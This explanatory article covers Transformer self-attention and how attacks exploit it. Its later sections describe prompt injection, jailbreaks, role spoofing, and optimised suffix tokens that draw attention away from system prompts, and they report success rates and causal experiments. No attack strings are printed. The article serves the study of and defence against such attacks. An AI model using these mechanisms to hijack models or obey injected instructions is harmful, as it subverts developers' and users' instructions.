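# Self-attention in Transformers and the attacks that manipulate it

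## How self-attention replaced step-by-step recurrence

The Transformer is the neural-network architecture used in nearly all current large language models and in many systems that process images and audio. It works on tokens, which are pieces of the input such as words, parts of words or small patches of an image. Each token enters the network as a vector (a list of numbers), which the network's layers repeatedly revise. Self-attention passes information between tokens. For each token, the model computes a set of attention weights that sum to one, with one weight for every token it may draw on. The token then receives a blend of those tokens' contents in proportion to the weights.

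Since the attention weights depend on the input, anyone who writes part of the input can partly influence them. A web page or picture that an attacker controls goes through the same computation as the instructions of the company that runs the model. Most research on this problem uses open-weight models because anyone can download their parameters and measure their internal attention. The property that made the Transformer better at long texts than the older networks it displaced also gives an attacker's text a short route to the answer.

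### Recurrent networks and their bottleneck

Before 2017 the standard network for text was the recurrent neural network, or RNN. It reads a sequence in order and keeps a running vector, the hidden state, which it updates at every token. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, give the update in essentially this form:

hₜ = σ(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the vector of the current token, hₜ₋₁ is the hidden state after the previous token, W and U are learned matrices, and σ maps each number into the range from 0 to 1. Because each state depends on hₜ₋₁, the network cannot compute its state at token 500 until it has computed the state at token 499, so n tokens take n sequential steps no matter how many processors are available. Information about the first token must also survive 499 updates of the same vector to be useful at the 500th, and each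 update mixes in new information.

The step-by-step chain also makes training harder. A network learns from an error signal sent backwards from its output, and in an RNN that signal must pass through every step. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1996) reviewed why this causes problems in the technical report *Long Short-Term Memory*. Each step multiplies the signal by a factor that depends on the network's weights. If the factor is always 0.9, a signal sent back 100 steps shrinks to about 0.003% of its original size, and the network learns nothing about distant tokens. If it is always 1.1, the signal grows almost 14,000-fold, and the weights may oscillate.

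Their remedy, long short-term memory (LSTM), adds memory cells to the network. A cell carries its stored value from one step to the next with a fixed weight of 1.0, so the error signal inside the cell neither shrinks nor grows. A learned input gate protects the stored value from irrelevant inputs, and a learned output gate keeps that value from disturbing the rest of the network when it is not relevant. In the journal version, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) reported that, in experiments on artificial data, LSTM could learn to bridge gaps of more than 1,000 steps.

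LSTM reduced the forgetting but still reads one token at a time. Early neural translation also had to compress each sentence into a fixed-size state. Sutskever and colleagues had one LSTM read an English sentence into a state of 8,000 numbers, regardless of the sentence's length, and a second LSTM write the French sentence from that state. One of their findings suggests that the distance between corresponding words mattered. When they fed in the English words in reverse order, the BLEU score rose from 25.9 to 30.6. BLEU rates a machine translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with human reference translations. Reversal leaves the average distance between corresponding words unchanged, but it puts the first English words close to the first French ones. The team had no complete explanation but believed that these short links made training easier.

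Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that the fixed-size vector was the bottleneck and did away with it. Their encoder, the half of the system that reads, keeps one vector hⱼ for every source word. Before the decoder, the half that writes, produces word i, it scores each of these vectors against its own current state. It turns the scores into weights αᵢⱼ that sum to one and takes the weighted sum:

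cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ hⱼ

A small neural network, trained jointly with the rest of the model, computes the scores. On English-to-French translation, with training sentences of up to 50 words, this attention mechanism raised the BLEU score from 17.82 to 26.75, and quality no longer collapsed on long sentences. An older phrase-based system still did better on the full test set, at 33.30. The decoder could now access any source word directly, but recurrent networks still produced the vectors hⱼ and the decoder's state, so the n sequential steps remained.

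Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the Transformer, a model without recurrence, in *Attention Is All You Need*. Other groups had already used self-attention, in which the positions of one sequence attend to each other, but nearly always alongside a recurrent network. To the team's knowledge, the Transformer was the first model to turn one sequence into another using self-attention alone.

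### Self-attention, step by step

A self-attention layer receives one vector per token. It multiplies each vector by each of three learned matrices to produce a query (used to find relevant tokens), a key (matched against queries) and a value (the information the token contributes to the output).

To update a token, the layer takes that token's query and computes its dot product with every key, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. It divides each dot product by √dₖ, where dₖ is the number of entries in a key. The result is the attention logit. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the logits become positive weights with a sum of one. Finally the layer multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the products. If Q, K and V are matrices that hold the queries, keys and values of all tokens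 as rows, the whole computation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

In this example with invented numbers, the input is "The dog barked" and each word is one token. Each key has four numbers and each value has two. The query for "barked" is (2, 0, 1, 0).

| Token | Key | Dot product | Logit | e^logit | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (10, 0) |
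| dog | (2, 0, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (0, 10) |
| barked | (0, 1, 2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (5, 5) |

Since dₖ is 4, each logit is half the dot product. The exponentials sum to 11.11, and dividing each by that total gives the weights. The output for "barked" is 0.09 × (10, 0) + 0.67 × (0, 10) + 0.24 × (5, 5) = (2.1, 7.9), which is mostly the content of "dog". In a trained model, this might be how a verb picks up information about its subject.

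Without the division by √dₖ, the logits would be 0, 4 and 2, and "dog" would take 87% of the weight instead of 67%. The effect grows with vector length, and real keys have many more than four entries. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance dₖ, so longer vectors tend to produce larger logits. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large logits push the softmax into a region where almost no training signal gets through, and they introduced the scaling to prevent this.

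The attention weights for each token sum to 1, so raising one token's logit lowers the weight of every other token. The calculation for one token doesn't depend on the result for an earlier one, so the layer can compute all n² dot products at once as a single matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do efficiently.

### Heads, masks and the residual stream

If each token gets only one weighted average, the information a word needs from different places gets mixed together. Vaswani and colleagues therefore ran eight attention heads side by side in each layer. Each head has its own learned matrices, which project a token's vector from 512 numbers down to 64, so the eight together need about as much computation as one full-size head. On a German translation test, a single head scored 0.9 BLEU below the best setting. Too many heads also lowered the score, from 25.8 with eight to 25.4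 with 32. When the team plotted the attention weights, some heads appeared to have specialised. Several connected the verb "making" to the distant words that complete its phrase, and two seemed to connect the pronoun "its" to the noun it refers to.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), from the AI company Anthropic, showed that the attention heads in a layer work independently. The 2017 description joins the outputs of all heads and multiplies the result by one large matrix, which is mathematically the same as giving each head its own output matrix and adding up the results. Because the heads are independent, it is meaningful to switch off a single head and see what the model loses, an experiment called ablation. The study also separated where a head copies from, which the attention weights determine, from what it copies, which depends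 on the value and output matrices. To have an effect, an attacker's token needs both a key that attracts weight and a value that changes the result.

Language models learn by predicting each token from the tokens before it. If a model had access to later tokens during training, it would simply copy the answer. The causal mask prevents this by setting the logits of all later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights exactly zero. In the example, suppose the query of "dog" is (1, 2, 2, 0). Its logits are then 1 for "The", 1 for "dog" and 3 for "barked". The mask reduces the weight of "barked" from 79% to zero, which leaves "The" and "dog" with half each. The original Transformer applied the mask only in its decoder, while its encoder attended in both directions. GPT-3 and many later language models have only a decoder, as Elhage and colleagues note, so the mask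 covers the whole input.

The mask also prevents a malicious document near the end of a prompt from altering the vectors of the instructions before it. The document can affect only later positions, but these include the positions where the model writes its answer.

Attention does not account for word order on its own. Without a mask or added position information, each word would get the same output in "dog bites man" as in "man bites dog". Vaswani and colleagues therefore added sine and cosine values, determined by each token's position, to the token's vector. They also tried position vectors learned during training, with nearly identical results.

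After attention comes a feed-forward layer, a small network that processes each token's vector separately:

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

In the 2017 model, the feed-forward network expands each position's 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero and compresses the result back to 512. It uses the same matrices at every position and takes no input from any other position. Attention is therefore the only way one token can influence another in a standard Transformer, and any effect of an attacker's text on the answer must pass through attention at some point.

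Both kinds of layer add their output to a token's vector instead of replacing it. Elhage and colleagues call the running sum the residual stream, and all later layers read from it. Information stays in the stream unless a layer removes it, so what a head copies from a malicious document in layer 5 may still be there in layer 30. Information can also pass through other tokens. If token B attends to the malicious text and token C attends to B in a later layer, C can receive the content without attending to the malicious text itself. This complicates experiments that block attention between two parts of an input, because information can usually take an indirect path too.

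### What the new design gained and what it cost

Vaswani and colleagues compared the two kinds of layer on three measures. In the table, n is the number of tokens and d is the length of each token's vector. O notation gives the rate of growth and leaves out constant factors.

| Layer | Cost per layer | Sequential operations | Longest path between two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | O(n² · d) | O(1) | O(1) |
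| Recurrent | O(n · d²) | O(n) | O(n) |

Path length is the number of steps a signal takes to get from one token to another. It grows with the distance between the tokens in a recurrent layer but is always one in a self-attention layer. Short paths make it easier to learn how distant words depend on each other, which was a main argument for the design.

The drawback of self-attention is the computation it needs for long inputs, shown in the first column. A self-attention layer needs n/d times as much computation as a recurrent layer, where n is the number of tokens and d is the length of each vector. For a 50-token sentence and vectors of 512 numbers, that is about a tenth as much. For a prompt of 100,000 tokens and vectors of 8,192 numbers, it is about twelve times as much, which is one reason recurrence has returned in state-space and hybrid models.

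For the sentences translated in 2017, self-attention gave better results with less computation. The larger of two Transformers scored 28.4 BLEU on a standard English-to-German test, over 2 points above the best earlier result, including those from ensembles of several models. On English-to-French it scored 41.8 according to the paper's abstract and results table, though the running text gives 41.0. Training took 3.5 days on one machine with eight graphics processors. The team estimated that the German result took about a third of the computation used for the strongest earlier system, an ensemble of convolutional networks. The smaller model trained in 12 hours and scored 27.3 on German, also a record, but its 38.1 on French was below several earlier systems. Three years earlier, Sutskever and colleagues had needed about ten days on eight older processors.

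A Transformer processes tokens in parallel during training and when reading a prompt, but it ordinarily generates text one token at a time. During training, the complete text is already available, and the causal mask lets the model practise predicting every token in a single pass. A trained model reads a prompt in the same parallel way, although its layers still run one after another. During generation, the next token does not exist yet. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, the software picks one and appends it to the sequence, and the model runs again. An answer of 200 tokens ordinarily takes 200 passes. Software usually saves the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid repeated work, but each new token still depends on the one before it. Vaswani and colleagues listed making generation less sequential among their goals for future research.

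Everything the model writes becomes part of its input, so all later tokens in a reply can attend to the first ones. An attacker who controls only the opening of an answer therefore has some influence over the rest.

### One sequence for every source of text

A chat assistant receives text from several parties as one sequence: the system prompt with the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, and often retrieved documents, web pages or the output of other software. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes a single continuous stream of tokens that also contains the earlier conversation and the model's own reasoning. With standard attention, every token in this stream can draw directly on any token before it. This helps a model connect a pronoun to a noun three pages earlier, but it also lets a sentence buried in a web page directly influence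 the first word of the answer. In a recurrent network, information from that sentence would have to survive every update in between.

Developers try to keep the sources apart with a chat template, a fixed format that uses special tokens to mark where each message begins and ends and which role it belongs to, such as system, user, assistant or tool. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) documents that these tokens differ between model families. System prompts are supposed to have more authority than user messages, and the model should treat tool output as information, never as instructions.

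Standard attention does not enforce this ranking. A role marker is processed like any other token, and it affects later tokens only to the extent that they attend to it, directly or through other tokens. The attention formula has no term for a token's source, and the causal mask only blocks attention to later tokens, so it does not block untrusted text that came earlier. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) accordingly treats delimiters and role labels as good engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

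A model could still learn to rely on the markers. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) points out that these special tokens are the only valid sign of a message boundary and that a Transformer with just two layers could use them to track roles. But training does not single out this solution, because the markers and the style of the text nearly always agree in ordinary conversations. A model that relies on style will do just as well on its training data and fail only when somebody makes the two disagree. Ye and colleagues used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on several models and found that writing style outweighed the role tags when the two conflicted.

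*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) makes a stronger claim. Transformers represent instructions and data in the same vector space, much as a conventional computer holds programs and data in the same memory. The preprint offers a proof that no such model can perfectly prevent attacks through its data unless something in the architecture enforces a separation. The proof rules out a guarantee, but it does not show how often attacks succeed, and a model that fails in 1 of 10 attempts is far less secure than one that fails in 1 of 10 million. It also leaves open how well a model would resist attacks once a designer adds the separation, which some defences attempt.

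### Terms for the attacks

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse. The attacker is usually the user, and the target is the developer's policy.

In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in data that the model will read, and the model follows them instead of its user's or developer's. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains an instruction to recommend him, possibly in white text on a white background so that an employer who screens applications with a model never sees it. Here the user is a victim, not the attacker. Usage varies in the literature, and Ye and colleagues also use "prompt injection" for jailbreaks in which a user's message imitates a more privileged role. Keeping "prompt injection" and "jailbreak" as separate terms makes it clear who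 is attacking whom.

White-box access means access to a model's weights and internal activations. An attacker who has it can read the attention weights and calculate how a small change to the input would change the output. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and look at the responses. Anyone can have white-box access to an open-weight model, but normally only the company has it for a closed commercial model. Some attackers fall between the two. The attacker in *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (2025) knows the user's instruction, the prompt format and even the vectors that make up the defence, but controls only the data.

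The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted, but studies differ in what they count as success. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* counts any response to the injected instruction. Ye and colleagues used a stricter test, in which a model with access to a computer had to summarise a web page containing a hidden instruction, and an attack counted only if the model uploaded a secret file to an outside server. Ordinary injections succeeded in 26% of attempts against gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and in 0–2% against the other models tested. Even those low figures apply only to the attack that was tested. Ye and colleagues also cite work in which human testers routinely broke models with near-perfect scores on safety benchmarks, so a rate close to zero may mean that the model is robust or only that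 little effort went into attacking it.

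## How a few tokens can take most of a head's attention

A head's attention weights sum to one, so tokens added to the input take weight from the tokens already there. The softmax formula gives the exact amount.

Let zⱼ be the attention logit of token j, and write exp(z) for e raised to the power z. Call the sum of exp(z) over all the original tokens Z_old, so that token j starts with the weight exp(zⱼ) / Z_old. Someone now adds tokens whose own exponentiated logits sum to Z_new. The numerator for token j stays the same while the denominator grows:

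new weight = exp(zⱼ) / (Z_old + Z_new) = old weight × Z_old / (Z_old + Z_new)

The added tokens together receive the rest of the attention, Z_new / (Z_old + Z_new). Srivastava and Panda (2026) state this result as a lemma in *Attention Is Where You Attack*.

Suppose a head attends to 100 ordinary tokens at logit 0 and a 10-token instruction at logit 2. The ordinary tokens contribute 100 × 1 to the softmax sum and the instruction contributes 10 × 7.39, so the instruction gets 73.9 / 173.9, or 42.5% of the weight. An attacker then adds five tokens at logit 5. Each contributes 148.4, which adds 742 to the sum and reduces every old weight to 19% of its former value. The instruction's share falls to 8.1%, while the five new tokens, about 4% of the input, get 81%.

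| Input | Ordinary tokens | Instruction | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ordinary tokens | 57.5% | 42.5% | – |
| The same, plus five attack tokens | 10.9% | 8.1% | 81.0% |
| 10,000 ordinary tokens | 99.3% | 0.7% | – |
| The same, plus five attack tokens | 92.5% | 0.7% | 6.9% |

Z_new grows in proportion to the number of added tokens but exponentially with their logits. A single token at logit 6.6 adds about as much to Z_new as five tokens at logit 5. *SSA* (2025) calls the extreme case softmax saturation, where one logit is so far above the others that the head puts practically all its weight on that token, whether or not it is relevant to the task.

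An attacker can't raise a logit without limit. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) derive an upper bound on the gap between a head's highest and lowest logits. The bound depends on the lengths of the incoming vectors and on how far the query and key matrices can stretch a vector. Most Transformers normalise the vectors before attention, which limits their length. The attacker chooses the tokens but not the matrices, which are learned in training and differ between heads, so the same token may score high in one head and low in another.

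The lemma also assumes that added tokens leave the old logits unchanged, which is only partly true in a real model. The causal mask prevents added tokens from changing the keys of earlier text. But from the second layer onwards, they can change the queries of later text, because attention in the first layer has already mixed some of the attacker's content into it. An attack may therefore work better or worse than the formula predicts.

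One of Srivastava and Panda's examples seems to show this. A head in Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 gave the system prompt 74% of its attention, averaged over the positions of the answer. After they put five optimised tokens before the user's request, those tokens received 74% of the head's attention and the system prompt's share fell to 10%. If the logits of the original text had stayed fixed, the system prompt's share would have fallen only to about 19% (0.74 × 0.26). The figures may not be fully comparable, because the paper also gives the system prompt's original share as 76%. But the gap is large enough to suggest that the attack lowered the system prompt's logits relative to the rest of the original text, as well as adding tokens that compete for attention.

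### Dilution in long inputs

The third row of the table has no attacker, but the instruction still gets only 0.7% of the head's attention because ten thousand ordinary tokens together outweigh it.

Only differences between logits affect the weights, so let Δ be the instruction's advantage over the ordinary tokens. With m instruction tokens and N ordinary ones, the instruction's share is s = m·exp(Δ) / (m·exp(Δ) + N). Solving for the advantage gives

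Δ = ln(N/m) + ln(s/(1 − s))

For a fixed share s, the second term is constant and the first grows with the logarithm of the length, so each tenfold increase in N raises the required logit advantage by 2.3. To keep 42.5% of the attention, the instruction needs an advantage of 6.6 among 10,000 ordinary tokens and 11.2 among a million.

The same arithmetic applies to the attacker's tokens. Five tokens at logit 5 take 81% of the weight in the short input but only 6.9% in the long one, where they would need a logit of about 9.1 to take 81%. This does little to help the developer, whose instruction had already lost nearly all its weight before the attacker added any tokens.

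Veličković and colleagues proved that dilution eventually affects every head in a standard Transformer as the input grows. The proof assumes a finite vocabulary, so only finitely many different vectors can enter the network. The feed-forward layers are continuous functions and attention takes weighted averages, so the vectors stay within a bounded region. All logits in a given head therefore lie within some range of width δ, however long the input. If the softmax uses a fixed temperature of 1 (the temperature divides the logits), each token's weight is at most exp(δ)/n, where n is the number of tokens. Every weight therefore falls below any given positive threshold once the input is long enough.

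How long that takes depends on δ. Veličković and colleagues measured it in Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B, two open-weight models from Google, on a source-code file of about 4,000 tokens. The spread averaged 5.69 across heads in Gemma 2B and 5.82 in Gemma 7B. With a spread of 5.69, no token in that file could receive more than 7.4% of a head's attention. But the widest spread was 14.78 in Gemma 2B and 32.74 in Gemma 7B. At those spreads, the limit only falls below 100% at about 2.6 million tokens for the Gemma 2B head and more than 160 trillion for the Gemma 7B head, so the theorem puts no practical limit on the sharpest heads. The measurements come from one harmless file, and an attacker would look for tokens that produce larger gaps.

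The theorem limits the weight on individual tokens, so it does not cover an attacker whose text grows with the input. If 5% of all tokens have logit 5 and the rest have logit 0, the 5% receive 89% of the weight at any input length.

Veličković and colleagues also trained a small model with a single attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. It was right 98.6% of the time on sets of 16, 53.8% on sets of 1,024 and 12.4% on sets of 16,384. Lowering the temperature whenever the weights were too spread out raised accuracy on the two larger sizes only to 57.7% and 14.0%. They regard this as an ad hoc remedy and see more promise in designs that do not rely fully on softmax, such as attention without normalised weights or attention restricted to nearby tokens.

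Another approach multiplies the logits by a factor that grows with the length of the input. The theorem does not apply here because the temperature is no longer fixed. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) lists YaRN and scalable-softmax among the methods that adjust logits for long contexts. Theorists disagree about how fast the factor should grow. The formula for Δ suggests log n, but it assumes that all ordinary tokens have the same logit. According to *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (2025), geometric models of the tokens also lead to log n, while models with random Gaussian logits lead to √(log n), because the gaps between the top logits shrink as the input grows. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) attributes such differences to how many other logits lie within each distance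 of the highest one. The leading tokens do not stand out from each other if the factor is too small, and the head attends to very few tokens if it is too large.

Rescaling raises the attention share of whichever tokens have the highest logits, including an attacker's. For the input with 10,000 ordinary tokens, it doubles all the logits, since ln 10,000 is twice ln 100. Without an attacker, the instruction's share rises from 0.7% to 5.2%. With the five attack tokens present, their logits double to 10 and the attacker's share rises from 6.9% to 91%, leaving the instruction with 0.5%. The numbers are invented, but they show why a fix for dilution does not defend against hijacking and may make it easier.

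### How much the output can change

Attention weights matter to an attacker only because they affect the output. In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, Hahn (2019) proved that in a softmax Transformer, one token's effect on the final position shrinks as the input grows. Replacing any one token except the last changes the final position's vector by at most a constant divided by the input length n. Because the logits are bounded, the share of attention any head gives the replaced token is also at most a constant divided by n, and a fixed number of layers can amplify the change only by a constant factor.

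These constants can be huge. If logits stay between −3 and 3, Hahn's formula gives a constant above 400 billion for a model with just two layers. The theorem guarantees that the effect on the final position is smaller than the original change only if the input is longer than that. It therefore puts almost no limit on how sensitive a trained model with dozens of layers can be on inputs of ordinary length.

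Hahn's theorem on hard attention comes closer to describing an attack. A hard-attention head gives all its weight to the token with the highest logit. For any Transformer with such heads and a long enough string of zeros and ones, fixing a small fraction of the symbols, say 1%, can make the output depend on only a bounded number of the others, however long the string is. The proof works layer by layer from the bottom, fixing symbols that score highest for many heads at once so that those heads ignore nearly everything else.

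An attacker who could do this would control the output almost regardless of what anyone else wrote. However, an attacker usually controls one block of text, whereas the theorem may place the tokens anywhere, including inside the developer's instruction. One per cent of a 100,000-token input is also 1,000 tokens. The proof shows that a suitable choice of tokens exists but does not construct one. Trained models also use softmax rather than hard attention, although Hahn cites studies in which their heads often concentrate on one or a few tokens and so behave much like hard attention. Hahn cautions that the results concern inputs of unlimited length. For any maximum length, it is possible to construct a Transformer that solves the problematic tasks perfectly.

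A Lipschitz constant measures how sensitive a function is to changes in its input. The function has Lipschitz constant K if changing the input by some distance never changes the output by more than K times that distance. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that standard dot-product self-attention has no such constant if its input vectors can be arbitrarily large.

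An example with one-number vectors illustrates their argument. Let three tokens be 0, 100 and −100, and let all the learned matrices equal 1. The first token's logits are all zero, so it attends equally to all three tokens and its output is 0. If the first token changes from 0 to 0.01, its logits become roughly 0, 1 and −1, and its output jumps to 57.5. Spreading the other two tokens further apart can make the jump arbitrarily large. Kim and colleagues designed a variant that scores tokens by distance instead of dot product and has a finite Lipschitz constant if queries and keys use the same matrix.

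In most Transformers, normalisation rules out such extreme vectors. Ordinary self-attention has a Lipschitz constant when its inputs are bounded, but Kim and colleagues point out that this is of little use if the constant is very large. In *How Smooth Is Attention?*, Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) showed that, for bounded inputs, the constant grows at most in proportion to √n, where n is the number of tokens. They observed growth closer to the fourth root of n on ordinary text in BERT and GPT-2, two early Transformer language models, but could also construct inputs to the attention layers that produced √n growth. Going from 100 to 10,000 tokens would multiply the sensitivity by about 3 on ordinary text and by 10 on the constructed inputs. For extremely long inputs, they proved another bound that does not depend on n.

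This growth is compatible with Hahn's result that a single token loses influence in long inputs, because the two results measure different things. Hahn changes one token and looks at one other position, while Castin and colleagues spread a change over all tokens in the most damaging way and add up its effects at all positions. An attacker who supplies an image can come close to this by changing every pixel slightly. Text offers less freedom because the attacker can only replace tokens with others from a fixed list. The Lipschitz results cover a single attention layer, so they do not directly measure the sensitivity of a complete model's answer.

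### Does a high weight mean a large influence?

Researchers who study attacks often plot attention weights and find that the model attends heavily to the attacker's text. In 2019, researchers disagreed about whether attention weights can show which text caused a model's answer. The dispute was mostly about text classifiers that combined a recurrent network with an attention layer.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether a model's predictions depended on its particular attention weights. For each input, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the model's own but left the prediction almost unchanged. They found such weights for a significant number of inputs. Suppose a classifier labels a film review positive and attends mostly to "brilliant". If it would produce the same label while attending mostly to "and", the weight on "brilliant"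 is a poor explanation of the label.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). Jain and Wallace had overwritten the weights separately for each input, bypassing the parameters that normally compute them. Finding alternative weights this way does not show that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained a second model to give the same predictions as the first while attending as differently as possible.

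Later work left the question open. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) acknowledges that both studies found very different attention patterns behind similar outputs. In its own tests on question answering and inference between sentences, however, the trained-adversary method failed to produce different patterns. How much attention can change without changing the output may therefore depend on the task. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) objects that an adversary has little room to find a different pattern if it must copy all the original predictions, including the mistakes. It also argues that a different pattern might be a second legitimate explanation, so the pattern is hard to interpret without knowing beforehand which explanations are plausible.

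A review can contain several words that each justify a positive verdict, and a model that relies on one of them could have relied on another. Jain and Wallace took the existence of such alternatives as evidence against treating attention weights as explanations. Their argument depends on whether an explanation has to be the only one possible. Research on attacks needs only the weaker conclusion that the weights alone do not establish which text caused the answer.

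Part of the reason is that a weight is only one of two factors in what a token contributes. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, rewrite a head's output for token i as

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), with f(x) = (x W_V + b_V) W_O

Here αᵢⱼ is the attention weight and f(xⱼ) is token j's vector after the value and output matrices have transformed it. Token j contributes αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), and the length of this vector is a simple measure of the contribution's size. In the example with five attack tokens, suppose the attack tokens' transformed vectors each have length 0.1 and point in the same direction as one another. With 81% of the weight, they add a vector of length about 0.08. If the instruction's transformed vectors each have length 2 and also point in the same direction as one another, its 8.1% of the weight adds a vector of length about 0.16, which is twice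 as long.

Kobayashi and colleagues found this kind of compensation in BERT-base. Earlier researchers had noticed that many of its heads give large weights to the separator token, which marks the end of a passage, but that changing those weights hardly affected the model's predictions. In 992 Wikipedia extracts, the separator's transformed vectors tended to be shorter where its weights were higher, with a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words. When no information from the text is useful to a head, it apparently directs its attention to a token that adds almost nothing to its output, a pattern now known as an attention sink. The transformed vectors were also shorter for common words than for rare ones, while the weights were barely related to word frequency.

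The decomposition explains how a model's attention can change with little effect on its output. Weight can move between tokens whose transformed vectors are short or nearly the same. This accounts for part of what Jain and Wallace observed, though Kobayashi and colleagues did not repeat the earlier experiments.

Length is still an imperfect measure of influence, because two long contributions that point in opposite directions cancel out. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) therefore also accounts for direction, using a dominance score that measures how much of a layer's total attention output comes from a given group of tokens. The score describes only what enters the residual stream at one layer, and later layers may amplify the contribution, cancel it or never use it.

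### Testing for cause

Researchers test whether a model's behaviour depends on a component or path by changing that part while the model runs and checking whether the answer changes. Studies of attacks often use ablation, attention knockout and activation patching for this.

Researchers can ablate a head by setting its output to zero. If the model then stops refusing harmful requests, refusal depended on that head under the conditions of the test. This does not show that the head computes the decision to refuse. The later layers may never have encountered a zero output from that head in training, and they may fail for that reason. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen heads is a useful control.

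An ablation that has no effect is even harder to interpret, because other heads may perform the same function. In each of three models, Srivastava and Panda switched off up to 20 heads that attended strongly to the system prompt, and at most one of the model's 39 to 50 refusals turned into compliance. Yet when they added tokens that drew attention away from the system prompt in the layers with many such heads, Mistral-7B complied with 72 of 200 harmful requests. They conclude that redirecting these heads does damage that removing them does not, because the rest of the network can compensate for a missing head but passes on a corrupted signal. That is plausible, but the added tokens can affect every head in the model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of these heads. A cleaner test would change only their attention and keep the input the same.

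Attention knockout blocks a path between two groups of tokens by setting the logits on that path to minus infinity, as the causal mask does. Ben-Tov and colleagues used it on 1,000 successful jailbreaks of Gemma2-2B-it, each of which added an optimised string of tokens, a suffix, to a harmful request. When they stopped the last few tokens of the chat template, which come just before the answer, from attending to the suffix in any layer, almost all the attacks failed. Blocking other paths from the suffix stopped the attacks only occasionally.

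The result shows that the jailbreaks needed this path, but it doesn't show why. Knockout removes the blocked tokens' content and also redistributes their attention weight to the remaining tokens. In the example at the start of this section, blocking the five attack tokens would restore the instruction's share from 8.1% to 42.5%. A jailbreak may therefore fail because the model no longer receives the suffix's content or because it receives more of everything else. One way to separate these explanations would be to delete the suffix's contributions after the softmax, without giving their weight to other tokens.

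Even if a knockout has no effect, the blocked tokens may still influence the answer through other tokens, or through a second path that the model uses only when the first is blocked.

Activation patching can test whether a set of activations is enough to produce a behaviour. The experimenter runs the model on two inputs, copies some activations from one run into the other and checks whether the behaviour appears there too. Ben-Tov and colleagues took 300 pairs of jailbreak attempts, one failed and one successful, with the same harmful request but different suffixes. They copied what attention had added at the final template tokens, in all layers, from the successful run into the failed one. In most pairs the failed attack then succeeded, even though the prompt still contained the unsuccessful suffix.

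Both prompts in a pair contain the same request, so the difference between the copied activations must come from the suffixes. The activations also include what the template tokens drew from the request and from each other, so the successful suffix may have worked partly by reducing those contributions rather than by adding its own content. Copying all layers at once also does not show which heads matter. Patching one head at a time would narrow this down, but it could miss an effect that needs several heads together.

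## Attention heads with known functions and how inputs misuse them

Researchers know what some attention heads do, and a head's function suggests how an attacker could misuse it. A head that copies useful text from earlier in the input can also copy malicious text. Showing that an attack depends on a head requires a causal test, such as ablation or activation patching, because neither the head's known function nor a shift in its attention to the attacker's tokens is enough. Researchers have run such tests on inputs with repeated tokens and on models trained on poisoned data. For heads that copy text in ordinary models, most of the evidence is limited to the head's known function or a shift in its attention.

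### Induction heads

An induction head continues patterns from earlier in the input. If token B followed token A earlier and A appears again, the head makes B more likely as the next token. Elhage and colleagues discovered these heads in two-layer models without feed-forward layers. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) then studied them in 34 Transformers of different sizes.

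The circuit needs two heads in different layers. Take the input "Ada Novak called. Ada", where each word and the full stop is one token.

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward. The vector of "Novak" now also records that "Ada" came just before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head computes a query from the second "Ada". As *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it, this query matches the keys of tokens marked as coming after "Ada". Only "Novak" carries that mark, so it gets most of the head's attention.
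3. The head copies the identity of "Novak" into the vector of the second "Ada", which makes "Novak" more likely as the next token.

A one-layer model can't do this, because the key of "Novak" would contain no information about its neighbour. The circuit works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never appeared in training. Olsson and colleagues therefore define induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random sequences. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raise that token's logit.

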